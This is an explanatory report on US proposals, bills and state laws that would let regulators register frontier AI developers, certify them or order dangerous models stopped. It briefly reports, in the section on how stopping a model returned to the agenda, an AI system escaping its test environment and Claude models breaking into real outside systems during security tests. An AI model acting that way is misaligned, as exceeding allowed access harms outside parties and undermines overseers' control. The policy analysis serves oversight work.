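# Regulators with Emergency Powers over Frontier AI: How They Could Be Designed and Whether They Are Lawful

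## Proposals for a frontier AI regulator and the law as it stands

A frontier AI regulator would be a public body with legal authority over the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. No US statute yet gives such a body the power to order a dangerous model stopped. Between late 2025 and December 2026, members of Congress, California's state government, the AI company Anthropic and one private citizen each proposed a version of that power, and several of those proposals are still changing.

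In these proposals and laws, a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models, and many US texts set the threshold at training that uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or has begun to. Most of the texts deal with catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack unsupervised, and leave everyday harms such as fraud to other laws.

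### What a regulatory agency does

Legislatures usually pass a statute that sets aims and limits, and leave an agency to write the detailed technical rules, which bind every company of a given kind. The agency also inspects companies by demanding records, sending in auditors and testing products. When it finds a violation, it can issue an order requiring that particular company to fix the problem or stop the activity, and it can fine the company or ask a court to do so.

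A federal agency normally makes a rule by "notice and comment". It publishes a draft, collects comments from the public, and then issues a final version, which takes months at best. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from July that Congress has not passed, would give a new official 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety plans in this way. An order against a single company can move faster, but the company normally gets a hearing first. An emergency order takes effect before the hearing, which makes it useful in a crisis but legally delicate.

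Some agencies are commissions whose members decide by vote. Commissioners usually serve fixed terms, and a president or governor often cannot dismiss them merely for disagreeing. Other agencies are offices inside a department, with a single head who answers to the department's secretary. The California initiative, a ballot measure proposed in December 2025, would have created a commission of seven appointed members. The July FRONTIER Act would create an office led by an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. One official can issue an order faster than seven commissioners, who have to meet first, but a president can also pressure one appointee more easily than seven.

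### Registration, certification, licensing and emergency orders

Suppose a company has finished training a model and wants to release it next week. Under a registration rule, the company must identify itself to the regulator and file the information the law lists, but it does not need permission to release the model. Under certification, the regulator or a private body it has approved also judges whether the company or its model meets a standard. Certification can be voluntary, but if the law forbids release without a certificate, the certificate works as a licence. Under licensing, release is illegal until the regulator approves it, so a delay by the regulator is enough to keep the model off the market.

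Under an emergency-order system, a model is lawful by default until an official finds it too dangerous and orders it suspended or restricted. The usual trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk". The July FRONTIER Act defines this as a present or impending risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage, with the model contributing materially.

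Much of the disagreement between supporters of licensing and supporters of emergency orders is about who bears the burden of proof. A licence applicant must show that its model is safe enough, whereas a government that wants to halt a lawful model must show that it is dangerous. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July bill puts this burden on the Secretary of Commerce, at a hearing that the developer can request after the order.

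The terms "licensing" and "kill switch" are easy to misread in this debate. The July FRONTIER Act would require government licences for independent verification organizations (IVOs), the private bodies that would assess the largest developers' safety measures, but not for models. "Kill switch" can mean a developer's own ability to shut its model down or an official's authority to order the developer to do it. A law can contain either one without the other, but an order achieves little if the developer has no means of carrying it out, and a shutdown mechanism does not help if the developer declines to use it.

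### What the law already requires

Congress has passed no frontier AI statute. What exists at the federal level is mostly voluntary. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws and bills up to June 2026, an executive order of that month set up a voluntary scheme in which companies give the government access to models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, has testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The White House has since set December 31, 2026 as the deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, reported. That deadline carries out a set of voluntary commitments, which the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026) described in *What's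 In A Name?*

One exception is an export control directive that the federal government issued on June 12, 2026, which CSIS notes cut off non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Washington has therefore already restricted a frontier model, using a legal tool that Congress made for controlling exports. But the directive only limited who could use the models, and did not rest on a general power to stop one.

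The states have gone further. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the state legislature's fiscal adviser, describes it as mainly a public reporting law, under which developers disclose their models' capabilities, intended uses, risks and safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework every year that explains how they identify, assess and reduce major risks. They must disclose whether they used an outside evaluator, but they do not have to use one. Brookings observed that much of this writes into law what the major companies already claimed to do.

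New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same model. Developers publish frameworks and report safety incidents to state officials, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Reports are due within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers (November 2026), in *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster (July 2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, called it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

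None of the three statutes, as these sources describe them, lets an official order a model stopped. CSIS looked for a requirement that developers be able to shut their models down fully, and found none in the newer California, New York, Illinois or Michigan bills. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, describes the three laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. He defends that choice, arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. But a California official who reads an alarming incident report has no power under SB 53 to halt the model.

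Courts may be a partial exception. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, complained that a proposed federal bill would make it harder than it is under existing law to get a court order against a frontier model (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). His complaint assumes that such orders are already possible, though a lawsuit is a slow and uncertain way to deal with an emergency.

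### From licensing to disclosure, 2023–2025

Much of the vocabulary of these proposals comes from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 authors at universities, think tanks and AI companies. It argued that frontier models pose an unusual problem for three reasons: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent the misuse of a model once it is in use, and models can spread quickly beyond anyone's control. A regulator that waits for harm may therefore be too late to recall the model. The paper proposed standards for developers, registration and reporting so that government could see what they were building, and some means of enforcement. It did not settle on one design for enforcement, but discussed a supervisory authority that could punish violations, and licences for releasing models and perhaps for developing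 them. It warned both of overregulation and of moving too slowly. According to CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated licensing that year.

California's SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, was the first serious attempt at a hard rule. It placed duties on developers, companies that supply computing power, and auditors. Its shutdown requirement was one of its most controversial provisions. The industry fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He then commissioned an expert report, which appeared in June 2025 and stressed transparency. Three months later he signed SB 53, a much lighter bill also by Wiener.

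Legislators also weakened the bills that passed. New York's RAISE Act originally required third-party evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California legislators added such a requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final text. CSIS concluded in mid-2026 that the strictest approaches had failed to gain traction while moderate ones became law, and that the kill switch in particular lacked support. This fairly described the record to that point but was a poor guide to the following six months.

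### A commission drafted by one citizen

The most complete design for an AI commission came from Alexander Oldham, a Californian with no campaign experience, who filed initiative no. 25-0034 with the state attorney general on December 1, 2025. His California AI Safety Commission would register frontier companies, review their plans for preventing harm, certify them each year, delay some expansions of their models' capabilities, and issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm. Fees from the companies it regulated would fund it. In a review dated January 20, 2026, the Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that the commission would probably cost tens of millions of dollars a year to run.

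The measure never reached the ballot. California cleared it for signature gathering on February 5, 2026, and Oldham withdrew it on February 26, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*. It would have needed 546,651 valid signatures. SFist, citing an interview he gave to Politico, reported that he wrote the measure without lawyers or consultants, used chatbots for help with legal points, and never meant it as a serious campaign. He blamed the withdrawal on "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI". OpenAI had asked the state's campaign watchdog to investigate his connections after it emerged that his stepsister was a senior Anthropic employee, which Oldham called a coincidence. Anthropic opposed the measure and denied any association with it.

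Oldham's proposal is useful because it answers, in one document, nearly every question that setting up a commission raises, from the qualifications of its members to the size of its fines. It is weak evidence of what a legislature would accept or a court would uphold, because an amateur wrote it and nobody enacted it. Its provisions also differ between versions: Ballotpedia lists "capability licenses" and a power to deny expansions, while the Legislative Analyst's Office, reviewing an amended version, describes annual certifications and a power to delay expansions in limited circumstances.

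### How stopping a model returned to the agenda

In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require the most powerful developers to submit their models to it before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In June 2026, Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a less demanding discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined disclosure and IVOs with a three-year preemption of state laws in the field. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about advanced AI.

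Obernolte and Trahan reworked the frontier provisions into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on July 23. The bill would authorize the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also bar states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on AI developers for catastrophic risk. Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the targets. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presented the bar on state duties as a way to prevent a patchwork of state regulations. In September the bill was still in committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* entry. None of the 11 AI bills that House committees approved over the summer had reached the floor by September 17, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

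Meanwhile, AI agents had begun to break out of test environments. The week the bill was introduced, Rep. Erin Houchin, one of its sponsors, said in a press release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan that an advanced system had just escaped its developer's testing environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Because of a misconfiguration, the models had internet access even though they had been told they were in a simulation. On September 16, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and Consumer Reports wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary transparency was no longer enough. It asked for binding government-written standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further.

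Newsom acted within days, issuing a September executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. He asked experts to consider a shutoff, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026), but the order did not itself require one. He also told agencies to speed up work on two new laws about auditors: SB 813, which sets up a framework for IVOs, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors.

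The experts answered on November 18 in the California report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, from the state's Government Operations Agency. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, one of its four outside advisers, also co-wrote the 2023 white paper. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists state-set standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and release, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. It covers both meanings of "kill switch", since companies would need verified protocols for shutting down their models and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

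Only legislation can give these recommendations legal force. On December 1 Newsom said he would issue a further order the following week so that agencies could prepare for AI safety laws before they pass. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026), a CalMatters story, adds that four lawmakers have drafted bills based on the report. A special session would let the bills take effect immediately, but calling one will probably fall to the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, who has promised to put "real shutdown authority into the law". Newsom's planned order could prepare staff and procedures but could not grant that authority.

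On October 16, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill written by Anthropic. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to halt a model. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department, and would have to weigh the harm of a blocking order to the developer, users and the public. Critics pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model. The bill would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Hashim thought the draft much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act, but said it had better provisions on company security and automated AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and would change.

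By December 4, Congress had three stronger proposals before it. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws, which reverses the bargain in the July bill. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on December 3, is a true licensing bill that would require approval before any release of an advanced model. Hashim and his co-authors think it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

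They rate the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, first published an outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal use and release. CAISI could require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of this would begin only after 18 months, but the Secretary's emergency power would start almost immediately. For over a year, the emergency order would therefore be the main federal instrument, without most of the testing meant to inform it.

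The table gives the position on December 5, 2026.

| Text | Author | Date | Status | Regulator | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Sen. Scott Wiener | 2024 | Vetoed, September 2024 | State officials | Developers had to be able to shut down their own models |
| SB 53 (California) | Sen. Scott Wiener | September 2025 | In force since January 1, 2026 | State officials receive reports | No |
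| RAISE Act (New York) | Assemblymember Alex Bores, Sen. Andrew Gounardes | December 2025 | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 | State officials receive reports | No |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Illinois legislature | July 2026 | Signed; takes effect at the start of 2027, audits from 2028 | State officials, with outside auditors | No |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Sens. Josh Hawley, Richard Blumenthal | 2025 | Bill, not law | Department of Energy | No release before government testing |
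| California initiative | Alexander Oldham | December 2025 | Withdrawn February 2026; never on the ballot | Independent seven-member commission | Yes, by emergency order |
| July FRONTIER Act | Reps. Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan | July 2026 | Bill, not law | Office in the Commerce Department | Yes, by emergency order of the Secretary |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Anthropic | October 2026 (leaked) | Company draft under revision | Commerce Department | Only if a federal court agrees |
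| California report | Government Operations Agency | November 2026 | Recommendations | State government | Proposes state power to order a shutdown |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | Late 2026 | Proposal, not law | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | December 2026 | Bill, not law | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Yes; release also needs prior approval |
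| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy, Don Beyer | November–December 2026 | Discussion draft | Commerce Department, including CAISI | Yes, by blocking release or by emergency order |

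## Which companies must register

An official who wants to stop a dangerous model first has to know which company runs it and whom to call there. Registration gives the regulator a list of the companies it oversees, a contact at each, and basic facts to check against their later reports. It is harder to decide which companies must register. If the test is too narrow, the next dangerous model may come from a company the regulator doesn't know about, but a test that is too broad makes companies with harmless models pay for lawyers and filings without making anyone safer.

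### The case for registering first

Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that registration should precede any other rule because "you can't regulate what you can't see". Early states mapped plots of land and recorded who owned them because they could not collect taxes otherwise. US agencies now keep registers of cars, medical devices, pesticides and securities offerings, and base their other rules on them. Hadfield calls this kind of knowledge "legibility", a term she takes from the scholar James Scott.

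She thinks frontier models are unusually hard for a government to observe. They are general-purpose, so a regulator cannot track them by watching one industry or one use. Nobody can tell what a model can do from its design, because training, not a programmer, produces the software. Private companies also hold most of the knowledge about these models. A safety agency can buy a car and crash it, but an outside laboratory cannot afford to rebuild a frontier model, and testing one through its public interface gives only partial information.

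Governments therefore know mainly what the companies choose to tell them, and eminent scientists disagree about whether the technology threatens humanity. Hadfield argues that a government doesn't need to settle that dispute before it opens a register, since the register would supply some of the evidence. This is the most persuasive part of her case, because a legislator who thinks the danger is exaggerated can still support registration.

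In July 2023, Gillian Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed registering models as well as their makers. A developer would report how much computing power and data it used in training, the number of parameters, the sources of the data, the tests it had run, and what it knew about the model's capabilities and risks. The model would not have to meet any standard. The developer would submit the report to the government in confidence, and experts on the registry's staff would read it.

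Commercial customers would face a penalty for buying access to an unregistered model, much as employers do for hiring someone without checking their right to work. If a filing revealed a serious danger, the government could suspend the registration, and customers would have to stop using the model. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch". It would need software that lets customers check a model's status continually, perhaps each time they send it a request.

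The off-switch in her proposal would give opponents of licensing reason to object even to a short form, because a developer could start selling without permission but could not continue after a suspension. Checks by customers would also miss a developer's internal use of its own model, since that use involves no customer.

### What the registers would contain

Hadfield wrote that the United States had no registration regime specific to AI, but New York is about to start one. Large frontier developers must register there by January 1, 2027, the day the RAISE Act takes effect. The state opened its online registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The office in charge is part of the Department of Financial Services, and the state attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit a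 week after the portal opened, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Under the statute in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a company must disclose its identity, every name it does business under, the addresses of its main office and its New York offices, and three contacts who will answer official inquiries. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50 percent or more, so a developer that goes public can stop naming most of its large owners.

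Companies renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the facts change or a frontier model changes hands. They pay a share of the office's costs instead of a fixed fee. The state publishes the names of the companies that have filed, but not their contact details.

The July FRONTIER Act, still a bill, has a registration clause that closely follows New York's. The U.S. House text has the same ownership percentages and the same three contacts. Companies would have to renew the federal statement every year, and a fee would cover the cost of running the register.

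New York can fine a company $1,000 a day for a missing statement, after notice and a hearing, while the July bill would allow $10,000 a day. A company that ignored New York's rule for a year would owe $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue at which the rule applies. The registration fine alone is too small to influence a frontier developer, though other penalties can be added.

Neither list of required contents includes any information about the models, such as their training data, test results or known dangers. New York's office could ask for this information, because it may require more than the statute lists. Otherwise, the information has to come from developers' other duties, such as publishing a report when they release a model. Under the July bill, large developers would also send the government a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their internal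 use of models. These registers would therefore give officials a contact at each company, but much less information than the register Hadfield proposed.

The July bill's register also lacks her off-switch. A large developer would need a current statement on the register to lawfully develop or operate a frontier model, but the clause gives officials no power to reject a complete statement or suspend one. They would need the bill's separate emergency order to stop a registered model.

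### The three tiers of the July FRONTIER Act

The July bill sorts companies first by computing power and then by money. The money tests cover the previous 36 months, include affiliated companies, and are reapplied on the first day of every month.

| Tier | Training | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ operations | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report safety incidents |
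| Large frontier developer | Same | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Register; publish a safety framework; hire an auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Same | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain a licensed IVO for continuing assessment |

A company has to register only if it meets both the bill's revenue test and its spending test. The spending test counts money for developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, however the company accounts for it. On its own, this test would cover a laboratory with large investors and few customers, which a revenue test would miss. Because the bill requires both, a laboratory that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would stay in the bottom tier and would not have to register.

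According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order against any frontier developer, including one in the bottom tier. The register, however, would list only the upper two tiers. The Secretary might therefore have to halt a model at a company that had never given the government its contact details. Extending registration to the bottom tier would fix this, and the form takes little work.

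These figures come from the July text, and Trahan's revised bill may not keep them. Hashim and colleagues noted that the revised bill, like Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, relies on IVOs to evaluate models.

### How a company counts its operations

An operation here is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. Engineers commonly estimate the total for a training run before it starts:

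operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust the model.

Suppose a company trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens:

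6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵

This is 10 percent below the line. With 600 billion parameters and the same data, the result is above it:

6 × (6 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 1.08 × 10²⁶

The smaller, 500-billion-parameter model may still cross the threshold, because the July bill also counts later training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. If that later training adds more than 10²⁵ operations, about 11 percent of the original run, the model becomes a frontier model. A developer close to the threshold therefore has to keep counting after the main run ends.

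Even a very large model can fall below the threshold if it uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, because the formula counts only that fraction.

The bill is less clear about a company that downloads someone else's frontier model and adjusts it slightly. The count includes the original training run, which would put the adjusted model over the threshold, but it is doubtful whether the second company has "trained" a frontier model in the sense the drafters intended. The bill requires officials to write rules on which changes to a model are substantial, but those rules may not settle the issue.

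### New York's revenue test

New York uses the same compute threshold but a different financial test. It defines a large frontier developer as one whose gross revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The revenue does not have to come from AI. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, the act covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate wholly or partly in New York. A Californian company with customers in Manhattan therefore has to register if it meets the revenue test.

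According to Mondaq, a legal news service, the earlier version of the RAISE Act applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for such training. Amendments in 2026 replaced that test with the revenue figure, which narrowed the group with the heaviest duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The change exempts young companies, but also a well-funded laboratory with few sales, however capable its models are.

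It also adds a delay. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 would not count as large in New York until January 2028. After the July bill's first year, a company that met the bill's monthly test in March would have 90 days to register.

### The California initiative's three tests

The withdrawn California initiative took a broader approach. As amended, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026) would have let the commission regulate a company only if the company met three tests.

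The first was a research presence in California. The company needed either its principal frontier AI research site there or at least 100 people in the state working mainly on frontier AI. Users in California did not count toward this test, so a company could serve millions of Californians from Seattle and avoid the commission by keeping its California research staff below 100.

The second test was scale. A company had to meet any two of these six measures:

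- a valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business;
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development;
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development;
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products or services;
- training that used more than 10²⁶ operations;
- more than 500 AI staff worldwide.

Registration is harder to avoid when a company can qualify under any of several criteria than when there is a single numerical threshold. For example, a company with no revenue could still qualify through its valuation and the capital it had raised.

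The third test concerned what the company's systems could do. The commission would define a level of capability at which systems posed a material risk of harm, including job losses and concentrated power as well as physical danger. It could use exam results, computing power, hours of independent work or other measurable criteria, and it would have to publish its methods before applying them to any company.

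A temporary definition would apply until the commission wrote its own, for at most 150 days after the commission began work. A system would qualify if it used more than 10²⁶ operations in training, could pass professional licensing exams in at least three of five fields, including law and medicine, or could work on complex tasks for more than 48 hours without human help. The definition excluded models with openly released weights, although releasing the weights would have required an assessment.

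### One company under each text

Northlight, an invented company, is based in San Francisco. It has 350 AI staff, 120 of them in California. Investors have put in $3 billion and value it at $12 billion. Over three years it has spent $1.4 billion on AI and earned $80 million in revenue. The last year accounted for $600 million of the spending and $60 million of the revenue. Northlight sells access to one model across the country and keeps the weights private.

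| Text | If Northlight trained the 600-billion-parameter model | If it trained the 500-billion-parameter model, and later training did not cross the line |
|---|---|---|
| July FRONTIER Act (bill) | Large frontier developer; must register but needs no IVO | Not a frontier developer |
| RAISE Act (effective January 1, 2027) | Frontier developer; reports incidents but need not register | Not a frontier developer |
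| California initiative (withdrawn; interim rules) | Must register; meets four scale measures | Must register if the model passes the exam test or the 48-hour test |

The smaller model might be nearly as capable as the larger one, since they differ by a sixth in parameters and use the same data. Under the July bill and the RAISE Act, the difference in parameters determines whether Northlight has any duties. Under the initiative it could matter much less, because the commission can also bring a company under its rules based on its model's performance.

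### What a compute line misses

A company can calculate in advance whether it will exceed a compute threshold, and an official can check the figure against records of the hardware used. Model test results and predictions of danger are easier to dispute.

Computing power doesn't directly measure what a model can do, and as training methods improve, developers can get the same dangerous capability from fewer operations. The clearest example is distillation, in which a developer uses a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. Mondaq reported that the earlier version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing power, but the amended act's definition, as given by Bot Mutiny, is based on the figure of 10²⁶ operations. A distilled copy of a frontier model could therefore fall outside that definition while posing many of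 the same risks.

A model can also become more capable after training if its operator uses more computing power for each answer. The initiative directed the commission to consider this "inference compute" when setting its capability threshold. The July bill's definition of a frontier model counts only the computing power used in training.

### How fixed benchmarks age

Capability tests avoid this problem but go out of date as ordinary models improve. Once cheaper models can also pass professional exams, a threshold based on those exams does little to identify which companies need watching, although the initiative's scale test would still have kept small companies out.

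Another interim rule in the initiative shows how a benchmark can stop working altogether. The rule determined when a company already under the commission's authority had made a "capability expansion" (a change large enough to require notice or review), not which companies had to register. One trigger was an improvement of at least 20 percent on any of four benchmarks, including MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

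If 20 percent means a relative gain, a model that scores 70 percent must reach 84. A model that already scores above 83.3 percent can never meet the test, because 1.2 times its score is more than 100. If it means 20 percentage points, no model that already scores above 80 percent can meet the test. Under either reading, the trigger would have failed for the strongest models, the ones the commission most needed to watch. Only a third reading, a 20 percent cut in errors, would still work near the top of the scale, and nothing in the text supports it.

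Oldham's draft let the commission name successor benchmarks by notice, and other triggers would have remained, including a 50 percent increase in computing power over the company's previous best system. But these safeguards depend on the commission noticing the problem and acting promptly.

### Who may move the line

Any fixed threshold will become outdated, so the power to change it matters as much as the threshold itself. The July bill would let the Under Secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but not lower them. It would require a review at least every two years, and any change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

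It is reasonable to let an official raise the threshold but not lower it. As hardware gets cheaper, more companies will train models with over 10²⁶ operations, and raising the threshold would exempt those whose models no longer stand out. Companies would also know that only Congress could extend the law to them.

But the bill also tells the Under Secretary to set each threshold where it best captures the models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms. Greater efficiency can make a smaller model dangerous, which is a reason to lower the threshold. An Under Secretary who concluded that a threshold should be lower could publish that conclusion but not act on it.

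The initiative would have let the commission raise or lower its capability threshold. The commission would have had to review the threshold at least once a year, and within 90 days if new systems went materially beyond what the current definition anticipated. An emergency revision would have taken effect on publication and lapsed after 180 days unless the commission confirmed it through ordinary rulemaking. Newly covered companies would have had 90 days to comply and could have challenged the definition in court. European law instead combines a lower threshold with a power to designate smaller models directly, according to CSIS.

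Hadfield's proposal sets the threshold on a different principle. She and her co-authors suggested starting just above GPT-4, the largest model available in 2023, because the government's knowledge did not extend to larger models, not because they thought danger began at that size. On this reasoning, the threshold should rise as officials come to understand the models below it. But Hadfield also accepts that smaller models may turn out to need regulation, and a regulator that learns this from its register would need the power to lower the threshold.

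## Certification and approval before a model is released

Registration identifies who is building frontier models, but it doesn't delay a release. A stricter law would require someone outside the company to assess a model before release, and it would need to specify what happens if the assessment is slow. No US statute on frontier AI does this yet. The withdrawn California initiative would have imposed a notice period, and the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill from December 2026, would require a licence. The July FRONTIER Act, still a House bill, would make the largest developers hire private assessors. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies.

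### Certification against the best existing practice

Under Oldham's initiative, as he amended it in January 2026, each company would have filed a "protection plan" explaining how it would prevent, reduce or compensate for five kinds of harm: job losses, safety risks, loss of human control, damage to democracy, and dangerous concentrations of power. The commission would have compared the plan with "demonstrated best practices", meaning measures that at least one frontier company had already used successfully and that companies of similar size could feasibly copy. A company that matched them would have received a one-year certificate.

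The certificate shortened the wait before a "capability expansion". Under the interim rules, a new model was one of several triggers for that wait. A company would also have had to file before letting a system work for more than 24 hours without a human check, weakening the safeguards on a model already in use, or first offering a system in California for medical diagnosis or law enforcement. Gaining more than five million new Californian users within six months also counted as a capability expansion.

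Certified companies would have filed a short form 14 days before release, and only an emergency order could have stopped the release. Uncertified companies would have filed 45 days before release, with an assessment of possible harms and a list of the steps they promised to take. During those 45 days, the commission could have drafted its own harm assessment, and the company would have had 15 days to respond. The commission would therefore have had to send its draft by day 30, or earlier to leave the commissioners time to read the response.

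To hold an uncertified company back for longer, the commission had to issue a delay order with four written findings:

- the company's plan was materially inadequate for at least one kind of harm;
- a certified company had shown that better practice was feasible at a comparable scale;
- the deficiency created a material risk of harm;
- the delay was necessary to stop the company from getting ahead of certified competitors with better protections.

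The order had to name the certified company whose practice it relied on and list the repairs it required. It could last at most 180 days, and the company could end it sooner by showing that it had made the repairs.

Suppose that Northlight, the invented developer described earlier, has no certificate, while its rival Eastmark has one. Both file notices for new models on the same day, and the commission objects to Northlight's at the last moment. The calendar might run like this:

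| Day | Eastmark (certified) | Northlight (uncertified) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Files a short notice | Files a description, a harm assessment and its commitments |
| 14 | May release its model | Waits |
| 25 | | Receives the commission's draft harm assessment |
| 40 | | Last day to answer the draft |
| 45 | | Receives a delay order (if the commission stays silent, may release its model) |
| 105 | | Submits evidence that it has made the repairs |
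| 135 | | Last day for the commission to act on that evidence |
| 225 | | The order expires, if the commission hasn't already lifted it |

If there were no objection, Northlight could release its model 31 days after Eastmark. The longest possible delay would put it 211 days behind, which is a long time in this industry.

If the commission missed a deadline, the law would treat the expansion as approved. The commission could avoid this by asking for more information in time, but the initiative forbade it to block a company through excessive requests, and a company could ask a Sacramento court for relief. Approval by default protected companies from a slow or hostile commission, but an overworked commission would have approved expansions without assessing them. If it received ten notices in a month and had the staff to assess three, the other seven companies could have gone ahead.

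The initiative left the commission one stricter option, which was to create by regulation a "high-risk" class of expansions that needed its approval first. This would have amounted to licensing. The initiative set no timetable for this class, so it is unclear whether the commission's silence would have counted as approval there as well.

### When every company is equally unsafe

This standard measures companies only against each other. Suppose the commission scores four developers from 0 to 100 on how well they detect a model that is evading their control. If Eastmark scores 80 and Northlight 40, the commission can delay Northlight and cite Eastmark as proof that Northlight could do better. If all four score 40, or even 5, that score is the best existing practice. All four then meet the standard for that kind of harm, and the commission can't make its second finding because no certified company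 has done better.

Oldham deliberately wrote this result into the measure. It barred delay orders that would hold back every frontier company or that were based on a weakness no company had overcome. The commission would have had only its emergency order, which required substantial evidence of a clear and present danger of catastrophe, an imminent loss of human control, or active circumvention of safety controls.

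The scheme had gaps even when one company was clearly safer than the rest. Delay orders applied only to uncertified companies, so the company with the best safeguards could have kept advancing on 14 days' notice, however dangerous its next model was. The commission would also have struggled to delay an uncertified company far behind its rivals, because it had to show that the company would otherwise overtake them.

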